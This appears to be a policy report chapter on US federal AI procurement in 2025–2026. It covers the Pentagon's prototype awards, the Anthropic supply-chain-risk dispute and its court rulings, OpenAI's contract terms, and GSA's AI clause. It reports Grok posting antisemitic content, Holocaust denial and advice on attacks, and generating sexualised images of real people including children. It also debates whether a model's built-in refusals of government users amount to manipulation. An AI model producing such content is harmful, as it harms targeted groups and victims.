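If CDAO had weighed safety records, xAI should have done badly. On 8 July 2025, six days before the announcement, its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised that weekend and removed the instructions it blamed for the posts. It had also just released a new model, Grok 4, without the safety report that its rivals usually publish, and researchers at those companies criticised the omission.

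In a September letter, Senator Warren's office (2025) complained that Grok had produced Holocaust denial and repeated false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and that it appeared to lack the usual safety filters, even giving advice on murders and terrorist attacks. Elizabeth Warren is a Democrat and a frequent critic of the administration, but many of Grok's worst posts had been public.

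xAI also seems to have joined late. Planning for the contracts began under President Biden, according to NBC News. Glenn Parham, a technical lead at CDAO who helped negotiate deals with AI companies, said that nobody had held a single discussion with xAI by the time he left in March 2025. "It kind of came out of nowhere," he told the network. Four months may be long enough to vet a company for a $2 million prototype, and the contract database lists the award as competed. His account doesn't show that officials skipped a step.

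xAI got the same contract ceiling and the same $1,999,998 as Anthropic, which had published its safety framework almost two years earlier. CDAO may have considered safety when it chose the companies, but it paid no premium for a better safety record. The criticism also didn't slow xAI's access to civilian agencies. In September, GSA agreed to offer Grok to the whole federal government for 42 cents per agency.

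### What the developers changed by December 2025

| Developer | Safety practices before its award | Main changes by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework since 2023; stricter safeguards and weight security for its top model from May 2025; testing agreement with CAISI | Signed the EU code of practice; published a compliance framework for California's law |
| OpenAI | Framework since 2023, revised April 2025; testing agreement with CAISI | Signed the EU code; began treating its most capable models as a high biological risk, with extra safeguards |
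| Google | Framework since 2024, revised February 2025 | Signed the EU code; extended its framework in September to cover harmful manipulation |
| xAI | Draft framework only; no safety report for Grok 4 | Signed the safety chapter of the EU code; published a final framework and a report on Grok 4 |

OpenAI first applied its extra biological safeguards on 17 July, a month after its own award and three days after the other companies' awards. It was following a framework it had revised in April, before its award, so the Pentagon probably did not prompt the safeguards. Google had also revised its framework once that year before it had a contract.

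xAI is the only one of the four whose published practices went from almost nothing to something comparable with its rivals', and the timing at first looks good for the Pentagon. The company published its final framework and the Grok 4 report on 20 August, five weeks after the award. But it had promised a final version long before. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and other developers had pledged to publish frameworks by the following February. It produced a draft on time, said the final version would take three months, and missed that deadline in May 2025, two months before the award.

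European law fits the dates better. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. On 31 July, xAI signed the safety chapter of the code of practice that companies can use to show they comply. Companies that sign the chapter commit to writing a safety framework, evaluating their models, reporting serious incidents and protecting their model weights. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. The European Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, so the companies were acting ahead of enforcement, but they already had written duties and knew when enforcement would begin.

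California then added a second legal reason when its governor signed a frontier AI law on 29 September 2025. The duty to publish a framework began in January 2026, and Anthropic released its compliance framework in December in direct response. No similar evidence links any of these changes to the Pentagon, though a redacted contract term might have encouraged them.

The new documents also varied in quality. One of xAI's conditions for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its apparent beliefs when pressured to lie. In late December, when xAI's framework had been in place for four months, users were getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children.

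If the prospect of defence contracts changed developers' published rules, it most likely loosened them. Biddle writes that OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and that Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work the following year. Both companies then won Pentagon agreements. They may have had other reasons for loosening their rules, such as competition with China or a shift in political mood, but these changes at least concern the Pentagon's work.

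### Did the Pentagon try to use its leverage?

The awards were arguably a missed opportunity. Officials could easily have asked Google and xAI to sign testing agreements like those of OpenAI and Anthropic before receiving contracts. Neither company announced such an agreement until May 2026, ten months after its award.

The department could make demands of AI vendors when it cared about the subject. In August 2025 it published a guide to the intellectual property rights that its officials should seek in AI contracts. Trope traces this concern to the early 2000s, when the Army and Air Force had trouble maintaining aircraft and other equipment because they had not bought the rights to the technical data. The guide is meant to stop AI vendors from gaining similar control over repairs and upgrades. In its July announcement, CDAO also described working with GSA to use the whole government's purchasing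 power, but the goal was AI production and computing resources.

The more charitable reading is that nobody designed these agreements to carry safety conditions. A prototype tests whether an idea works, and a department that has committed $2 million may reasonably leave the hard requirements until it knows what it wants to field. The department was also still trying to attract technology companies. In Trope's account, several administrations had tried to coax them into defence work, with mixed results. Google had declined to seek further work on Project Maven, an earlier military AI contract, after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter. Officials who remembered that would have hesitated to impose many conditions on the developers at the outset.

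In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, Rozenshtein (2026) notes that Congress had imposed some reporting requirements on military AI but no substantive rules about its uses. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that Congress could specify both what the military may buy and what companies must build into the systems they sell it. Congress did not order a security framework for AI contracts until December 2025, five months after the last of the awards.

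This second reading explains the thin terms of summer 2025 fairly well, but it is less convincing as a reason to wait. According to Biddle, the prototypes became the basis for AI tools that the Pentagon now runs on classified networks. The department therefore had the most bargaining power when it had four suppliers and had committed almost nothing to any of them. When it reopened the terms in early 2026, it pressed for fewer limits on its own use of the models.

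There is no public sign that the Pentagon tried to use its purchasing power to improve safety, so the awards are poor evidence that doing so fails. Developers might well have rejected demanding conditions for contracts of this size. But publishing a safety report before each release, or letting CAISI test the model, would have taken xAI little effort. As a newcomer with a damaged reputation, xAI also had more reason than its rivals to accept such a requirement.

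## The dispute over vendors' limits on military use

In early 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a buyer to push AI developers to loosen their limits on military use. It asked every AI vendor to permit any lawful use, even where the vendor's own usage policy prohibited it. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two. The government then went well beyond cancelling a contract, and two courts have since disagreed about whether it acted legally.

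### The January memorandum

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024 under a usage policy looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 this policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model itself would identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike.

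The argument over those two bans began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later set out the undisputed facts. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft wording by email from December until early March.

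On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the demand into a rule for all vendors. In an AI strategy issued that day (Department of War, 2026), he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. Tillipman points out that this wording could cover the safeguards developers build into their models as well as their contract terms.

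Hegseth also gave officials two "primary" criteria for choosing a model, which were how well it did on new benchmarks of "objectivity" and whether the vendor could get its latest model to the military within 30 days of public release. He listed testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not based on a statute. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater danger to the department than "imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.) Supporters of safety conditions want agencies to favour vendors that test more, but under Hegseth's criteria, a developer that spent two extra months testing its military version would do worse than one that skipped the tests.

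### The deadline and the stop order

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold "veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses, under the threats of exclusion and compulsion described earlier. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

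At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have stopped a military aircraft maker from using Claude in its payroll office.

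Hegseth signed the formal determination afterwards, on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum by Michael dated the day before. Michael was still negotiating, and on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

Hegseth used two laws, and the differences between them have shaped the litigation. Section 3252 of the military code, which dates from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems when "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers information technology more broadly, and refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its function. Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.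 Anthropic could challenge the use of Section 3252 in an ordinary federal court, but Congress reserved challenges under the 2018 Act for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so the company had to sue twice.

### The ruling in California

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the designation under the older law, but left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers. Her injunction could not cover the exclusion under the 2018 Act, which the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war.

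Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. Michael had feared that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model running on the department's systems, and the government did not dispute this. Anthropic also cannot see the military's prompts. Each new version is a separately trained model, which the department tests before use. By the summer the government had stopped defending the claim about mid-operation interference and argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was in itself no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

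The remaining issue was trust. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press, and Lin took this as direct evidence that officials were punishing the company for speaking publicly. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the dispute reached the press. The government's later conduct also made its fears hard to believe. In April, according to news reports she cited, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

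Lin therefore held that the measures were illegal retaliation for protected speech, that Anthropic should first have had notice and a chance to respond, and that the company did not meet the older law's definition of a risk. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### The ruling in Washington

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

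The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and saboteurs in mind, so the word required a bad motive. The majority used a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to arrange or control skilfully. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals had stopped government users more than once. On the majority's reading, this counted as manipulation because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

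The majority found a risk whether or not Anthropic had a kill switch, because the company shapes each new version through training and the judges thought the military could not rely on models "trapped in amber". They also accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. They disagreed entirely with Lin on speech, holding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation. They said the lack of advance notice did no harm, since Anthropic had replied to the charges afterwards and Hegseth had rejected its reply in June.

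Henderson read the same list of verbs the other way. Because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she concluded that it means something similarly deceptive. In her view, Congress was not guarding against contractors that openly enforce limits the government dislikes. Kappler, a lawyer at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), writes in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that an ordinary licence restriction can now turn a supplier into a security threat. CCIA had backed Anthropic in court, but his observation follows from the majority's definition.

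The two rulings disagree mainly about the government's motive; the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The D.C. Circuit majority is more convincing about the exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems, because Hegseth had demanded the same term from all vendors before Anthropic's refusal became a public fight. Lin is more convincing about the posts of 27 February, because no contract term could explain a ban that extended to housing and veterans' agencies and to the private business of every defence contractor.

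On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the full court has reversed panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

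The exclusion remains in force in the meantime. It covers only work for the department, so a contractor may lawfully use Claude for other customers. But lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

### The buyer's case

Missile makers do not review the military's target lists. Voters choose the president, Congress funds the military and can investigate it, and courts can hear complaints about what it does, but none of these checks applies to the managers of an AI company. The D.C. Circuit's majority made the point in constitutional terms, writing that "in our Republic, it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks of a new weapon (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

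A vendor's limits also cause practical problems in a war. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. Commanders can't plan operations that depend on such a call. After the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked the contractor Palantir about Claude's part in it. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection, and Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, but officials had reason to wonder whether it would object to a later operation. Anthropic might also add to its two current bans. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

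AI makes all this worse, because a model carries its maker's choices with it. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of values, and an operator who meets an unexpected refusal can't open the model and repair it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. A deployed model never changes, but that only partly reassures a buyer that wants each new version within 30 days. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

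This is a very good argument for buying from another vendor but a weaker one for calling the company a threat, because every developer trains its own values and refusals into its models. If the power to shape a model's next version is a security risk, OpenAI, Google and xAI pose the same risk, and the Pentagon has not excluded them.

### The vendor's case

Anthropic had different reasons for each ban. Its objection to use in autonomous weapons was technical. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake would have grave consequences. Similarly, an engine maker that had never tested its engine at high altitude would refuse to certify it for a fighter, and that refusal would not be an attempt to control the air force. Anthropic's objection would no longer apply once a model proved reliable enough.

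On surveillance, Amodei made one technical point, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But his main claim was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. An official could fairly reply that this is a judgement for legislators. Anthropic's answer is that a seller needs no special standing to decline a sale. It had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. It also had no technical means of enforcing either ban inside military systems, so the dispute was entirely about what the department would promise.

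The argument about deterrence also concerns companies other than Anthropic. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told Lin's court that the government's measures would chill professional debate about the technology's dangers, and trade associations reported that their members feared the same treatment. Henderson thought that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. These are predictions by people with an interest in the outcome. But deterrence matters for safety because a developer usually learns about a model's weaknesses before its customers do. If a company can lose its standing with every defence contractor by admitting that a model is unfit for some use, its lawyers will advise it to say less.

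The Yale Journal on Regulation noted that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Doing so would have preserved its freedom as a buyer and given other vendors much less to fear. The government's failure to try this is the hardest part of its conduct to defend.

### Leaving the limits to Congress

A third view is that AI companies and the Pentagon are both poorly suited to write the rules on surveillance and autonomous killing. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to decide these questions, as does Rozenshtein, the Minnesota law professor, who nonetheless filed a brief on Anthropic's side. The military can evade a vendor's ban by changing supplier, whereas a statute would bind it whatever model it used.

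Legislation would also fit inside the contract language that the Pentagon already insists on. If Congress barred the military from using AI to analyse Americans' personal data in bulk, "any lawful use" would exclude that analysis in every contract, without negotiation. Such a law would have given Anthropic the limit it wanted while keeping Hegseth's clause, and the department could not have complained that a private company had made the rule.

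Legislation is slow, and a fixed rule about what AI can do reliably would soon be out of date, so Congress would do better to require proof of reliability than to ban specific models. Government lawyers would still interpret the statute, sometimes in secret. Axios reported in April, when Google signed its Pentagon agreement, that Congress had stalled on military AI. Until Congress acts, "any lawful use" terms let the military do anything existing law allows.

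### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, OpenAI said that it had made its own deal with the Pentagon. It claimed to protect much the same ground as Anthropic's two bans. Tillipman has compared the published terms with what Anthropic wanted, and the main differences are these:

| Point | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Vendor's usage policy, with two bans | Any lawful use, tied to named laws and policies |
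| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "intentional" surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Existing policy on autonomous weapons |
| Who interprets the limit | The vendor | Largely the government |
| Where the model runs | On military or contractors' systems, out of the vendor's reach | In the cloud, with the vendor controlling access |
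| Technical safeguards | Training, plus monitoring that cannot intervene | Filters that the vendor runs and updates |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the surveillance clause on 2 March. Under it, OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" such as the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The reference to the law may reinforce the ban, or it may limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. If government lawyers concluded that the military may lawfully buy and search Americans' location records, the clause would still forbid the search on the first reading but not on the second. Tillipman thinks the structure favours the second reading.

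OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", which should stop the Pentagon from expanding its permitted uses by rewriting a policy. That would be an improvement over a plain "any lawful use" clause, but outsiders cannot tell how this wording works without the full text.

The word "intentionally" narrows the prohibition on domestic surveillance, and Tillipman warns that it may leave the prohibition with little or no effect. An analyst might ask the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and receive a list that includes forty Americans whom nobody set out to watch. The government can say that it has complied unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable by-products. Anthropic's proposed ban on mass surveillance was also somewhat vague, since someone has to decide how many people count as "mass", but it did not depend on the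 user's purpose.

OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud and that staff with security clearances stay involved. It can therefore watch for misuse, which Anthropic could not do with the Claude models on military systems. Tillipman believes the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's structure partly because it removed the risk that a vendor might disable a model during an operation. That explanation is hard to reconcile with cloud deployment, because a company that controls access to a running model can interrupt it more easily than one that has handed over a copy. If fear of interruption had driven the Pentagon's decisions, OpenAI's terms should have worried it more than Anthropic's.

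OpenAI calls its filters, monitoring and access controls a "safety stack" and can update them itself. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because a filter can stop a forbidden use as it happens, while a contract claim comes months later. The published terms don't specify what happens when the filter blocks something lawful. Hegseth's instruction to use models free of such constraints suggests the department would want the lawful use to go ahead. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

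The surveillance clause was not in the version of the deal that OpenAI first announced. OpenAI added it after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and a user boycott of OpenAI had helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Altman admitted that the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Along with the new clause, OpenAI said the Pentagon had confirmed that defence intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. This last limit is probably the firmest, because applying it requires knowing only who the user is, not what anyone intends.

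### The later deals

Altman expected a rival, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". Google went some way in that direction in the first big agreement that followed, reportedly agreeing in April to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. OpenAI had kept control of its own safety settings two months earlier.

The terms of the remaining deals are much less clear, including those of the July group that Senator Warren complained about. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined GenAI.mil after the deadline for putting "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. If officials followed Hegseth's order, the contracts for both products include that language, regardless of any other limits the companies obtained.

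Too few terms are public to show that each deal was looser than the last, but the two deals whose terms are best known fit that pattern. The Pentagon's bargaining position explains why, since each new supplier makes it easier to do without the next one that objects.

### What the Pentagon's leverage changed

Although Anthropic's refusal drew the attention, the company had already widened what the military could do under its usage policy and then offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's basic rule, and Google gave up control of its filters. The pressure did change what developers would agree to, almost always towards fewer limits on the buyer. The changes concerned usage terms and model refusals in government versions, which are easy to separate from the commercial product. None of them required a developer to test its models more, report more incidents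 or guard its weights better.

The one clear tightening came after pressure from OpenAI's own staff and private chatbot users, which led the company to strengthen its surveillance terms within three days. Such public protest is hard to sustain, and here it changed a single clause whose strength is doubtful. Even so, private customers influenced a government contract faster than any government contract has been shown to affect what they get.

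Competition between vendors helped the Pentagon find a replacement for Anthropic within hours, and it could also help a government that wanted safety. If a government required dangerous-capability tests and one developer refused, it could turn to another just as easily, provided at least one good developer agreed. Several developers already let CAISI test their models, so such a government would start from a stronger position than Hegseth did.

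The D.C. Circuit's ruling may affect safeguards directly. Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse help with biological and chemical weapons, and under the majority's definition of manipulation, any built-in refusal that blocks a government user might qualify, however good the reason. An agency would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security, and it is very unlikely to object to that particular refusal. It is more likely to object to cyber safeguards, because they block the help that military hackers want. A developer that wants to avoid exclusion therefore has some reason to give the government a version with fewer cyber safeguards.

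The same law could serve the opposite purpose. An intruder who tampered with a model's weights before delivery would be sabotaging the product even on Henderson's narrow reading. An agency could therefore use the 2018 Act against a developer whose poor security made such tampering easy, if no less drastic measure would reduce the risk. The exclusion covers contractors' work for the agency as well as direct sales, so it would threaten much more revenue than a cancelled contract would. In his January strategy, Hegseth asks vendors for fast delivery and freedom from usage limits but makes no such demand about their security.

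## What became of safety requirements in US federal contract terms

On 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, GSA published a draft AI clause for its contracts. Like the Pentagon's January strategy, the draft would have let the government use a model for any lawful purpose. GSA rewrote the clause in June and again before it took effect on 19 October. The three versions are a good test of two complaints about using purchasing to promote safety: that vendors weaken the requirements, and that political goals displace safety goals.

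### Federal guidance before the clause

In September 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued M-24-18, a memorandum on buying AI. Its strictest requirements covered AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit. An agency buying such a system had to get enough information from the vendor to assess and test it, and had to keep monitoring it in use. OMB also wanted vendors to report serious AI incidents and malfunctions, including those that involved no data breach.

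M-24-18 dealt mainly with harm from an agency's own use of a product. It left dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone design a pathogen, mostly to Biden's executive order on AI, which required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government whether or not they sold to it. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

OMB replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22 in April 2025. Agencies still had to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, a single category that combined the two used under Biden, and contracts still had to bar vendors from training commercial models on agencies' non-public data without permission. The new memorandum put more weight on competition, avoiding dependence on one vendor, and buying American AI. The law firm Bradley (2026) reads it as directing every agency to adopt requirements similar to those in GSA's clause.

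Requirements for ordinary product testing therefore mostly survived the change of president. But OMB's new guidance did not replace the lost duty to share safety test results, although a contract condition could have restored that duty for any developer that sells to the government.

### The order against "woke AI"

Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI", Executive Order 14319, specified more concretely how contracts would change. It gave OMB 120 days to write guidance and required every later contract for a language model to include the order's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If a vendor broke the principles and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency could end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

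OMB issued M-26-04, its guidance on the order about ideology, in December 2025. Vendors can show compliance largely through documents, such as their acceptable use policy and a model or system card. Frontier developers also use system cards to report dangerous-capability tests, so the order has given contracting officers a reason to collect the main document that a safety condition would require. But the officers have no duty to read the test results on weapons, and a bad result would not breach the contract.

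Tillipman cited the Department of Energy's letter to its contracting officers as an example of how quickly policy can enter contracts. The letter also added a legal threat by calling compliance material to award and payment. Under *Escobar*, an agency's label is relevant evidence that a term is material but doesn't settle the question, so the label gives a whistleblower a somewhat better chance under the False Claims Act.

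Neutrality is hard to judge in such a lawsuit because honest experts can disagree about whether an answer on affirmative action is ideological. The department applied the government's strongest contract penalty to the AI policy that is probably hardest to enforce that way.

### One clause in three versions

GSA first tried to move fast. Sheppard Mullin noted that it released the March draft through the process for updating its Schedule contracts, not through formal rulemaking, and allowed only two weeks for comments. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) says GSA meant to add the clause to all Schedule contracts, including existing ones. GSA extended the deadline to 3 April but warned that it would not formally respond to comments (GSA, 2026). Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called the draft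 the most comprehensive attempt so far to define contractors' duties when they use AI in federal work.

After industry objected, GSA slowed down. On 17 June it requested comments on a new draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and in July it held a listening session. Robles (2026) reported the contractors' verdict that month in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*. More than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline. Software industry groups, including BSA and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), mostly wanted narrower duties and clearer rules on neutrality.

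GSA issued the October text as a class deviation, a standing departure from its regulations that contracting officers can use immediately. It lasts until GSA rescinds it or completes formal rulemaking.

| Requirement | March draft | June draft | October text | Who pressed for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Government owns inputs and outputs; no training on them | Protects vendors' existing data | Also covers records that reveal how the government works | Tillipman (records); PSC (vendors' property) |
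| Notice within 72 hours | Confirmed or suspected security incidents | Known failures to follow the clause | Material violations of the clause | Unclear |
| Flowdown | Contractor answers for every AI supplier | Whole supply chain, by role | Subcontractors that do AI work and handle government data | Nvidia, Palantir, PSC |
| Origin of models | American AI only | American AI where possible | Foreign-control terms need not pass to fully open models | Nvidia, BSA |
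| "Any lawful" use | Licence for any lawful government purpose | Removed | No reported return | Contractors |
| Refusals | None based on the vendor's policies | Removed | No reported return | Electronic Frontier Foundation |
| "Unbiased AI" | Commercial efforts at neutrality | Stricter duty | Reasonable efforts at accuracy | Industry and civil liberties groups |

Most of the requirements got weaker, which supports the first complaint, but some changes strengthened the clause. Will reported that the June draft let the government suspend a model until the vendor fixed its performance, while the October text lets it suspend a model at any time. Jenner & Block found the June draft stricter on unbiased AI than the March one, though GSA cut most of the unbiased AI language in the autumn. The biggest deletions removed the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals, which made the clause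 better for safety.

### What GSA would bargain over in March

The last paragraph of GSA's March draft let an agency and a vendor agree to change some terms when they placed an order. They could rewrite the data and licensing terms, so a vendor could in principle have negotiated away the "any lawful" use term. They could also drop the vendor's duty to warn the government about weakened guardrails, but they could not change the neutrality principles or the ban on foreign AI.

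The penalties were uneven in the same way. Under the draft, a vendor that lost its contract for breaking the neutrality principles would have had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs, but there was no such charge for a model that turned out to be dangerous. The October text caps these costs at 25% of the affected order.

GSA's March draft also required contractors to disclose whether they had modified a system to comply with other regulatory frameworks. The awkward wording seems to cover European rules and commercial standards, and perhaps state laws. A developer that had added safeguards to satisfy the EU would have had to report them within 30 days of winning the contract. Supporters of safety conditions would want GSA to count such safeguards in the vendor's favour, but the draft gave no credit for them.

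GSA wrote that the ban on refusals did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights, a limit that critics tended to overlook. Refusals that came from training would probably have stayed. Separate filters, like the classifiers on Anthropic's Fable, would have been much more vulnerable to the ban, because a vendor can switch them off without changing the model. Developers that rely on filters to block help with weapons would have had the most to lose if GSA had kept the term.

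### What the October text requires on safety

No version of GSA's clause seems to have required a dangerous-capability test, a published safety framework or protection of the developer's model weights. The nine-page March draft contains no such term. Accounts of the October text do not describe one either, including Will's, Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) and Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), which quotes several paragraphs of the text. GSA seems never to have proposed these requirements, so their absence is not the result of vendors weakening them.

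The October text does include some weaker safety terms. The vendor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens a model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. The notice must describe the change, how the vendor evaluated it and any harm the vendor found. GSA's March draft included a similar duty, and GSA kept it through both rounds of comments, perhaps because it places little burden on vendors. Zava points out that the seven days run from when the vendor identifies the change, so the notice may come after the weaker model is in use.

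The contractor must also make reasonable efforts to let the agency try a replacement model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure into their own contracts. This is one writer's advice and doesn't show that any company has done so. But it is a small example of how Tillipman expects federal terms to spread, and the term Zava likes best directly benefits the buyer.

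The only reported term on model weights requires vendors to delete government data and custom work, including any fine-tuned weights, when a contract ends, and to document the deletion. This protects the agency's information from the vendor but does not protect the vendor's master copy of the model from theft.

The clause requires 72-hour notice, but the trigger has changed. In March, GSA used the legal definition of an information security incident, which covers threats to data and computer systems. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the June trigger as a known failure to follow the clause, and Wiley describes the October one as a material violation. If a private customer found that a model gives detailed help with making a nerve agent, and the government used the same model to summarise letters, the vendor would probably owe the government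 no notice under any of the three versions, because it would have lost no government data and broken no term of the clause. M-24-18's duty to report serious malfunctions might have covered a similar failure in the agency's own system.

Perhaps the most useful term for safety is the government's right to run its own automated tests on the deployed system, for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The vendor must make best efforts to supply the tools. An agency could therefore test now, with CAISI's help, whether its chatbot would help someone break into a network, and suspend the chatbot if it would.

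GSA has given agencies the right to test AI systems but does not require them to do so. The right covers the system as configured for government staff, not the underlying model, so a vendor whose system failed a test could tighten the filters for government users without changing them for other customers.

### Obligations that follow the data

The flowdown rules changed more than any other part of the clause. In June, GSA wanted the duties to reach every company behind the model. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) noted that these included developers that might have no part in the main contract. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it did not control. It urged GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no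 authority to make a government-wide rule, as Will reported in August.

Nvidia objected that a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download may never see government data or sign anything with a contractor, so it could not accept the duties and agencies could not use its model. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer. GSA largely agreed. The October text defines a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data, and the clause applies to it only if it also works on designing, developing, deploying or running the model.

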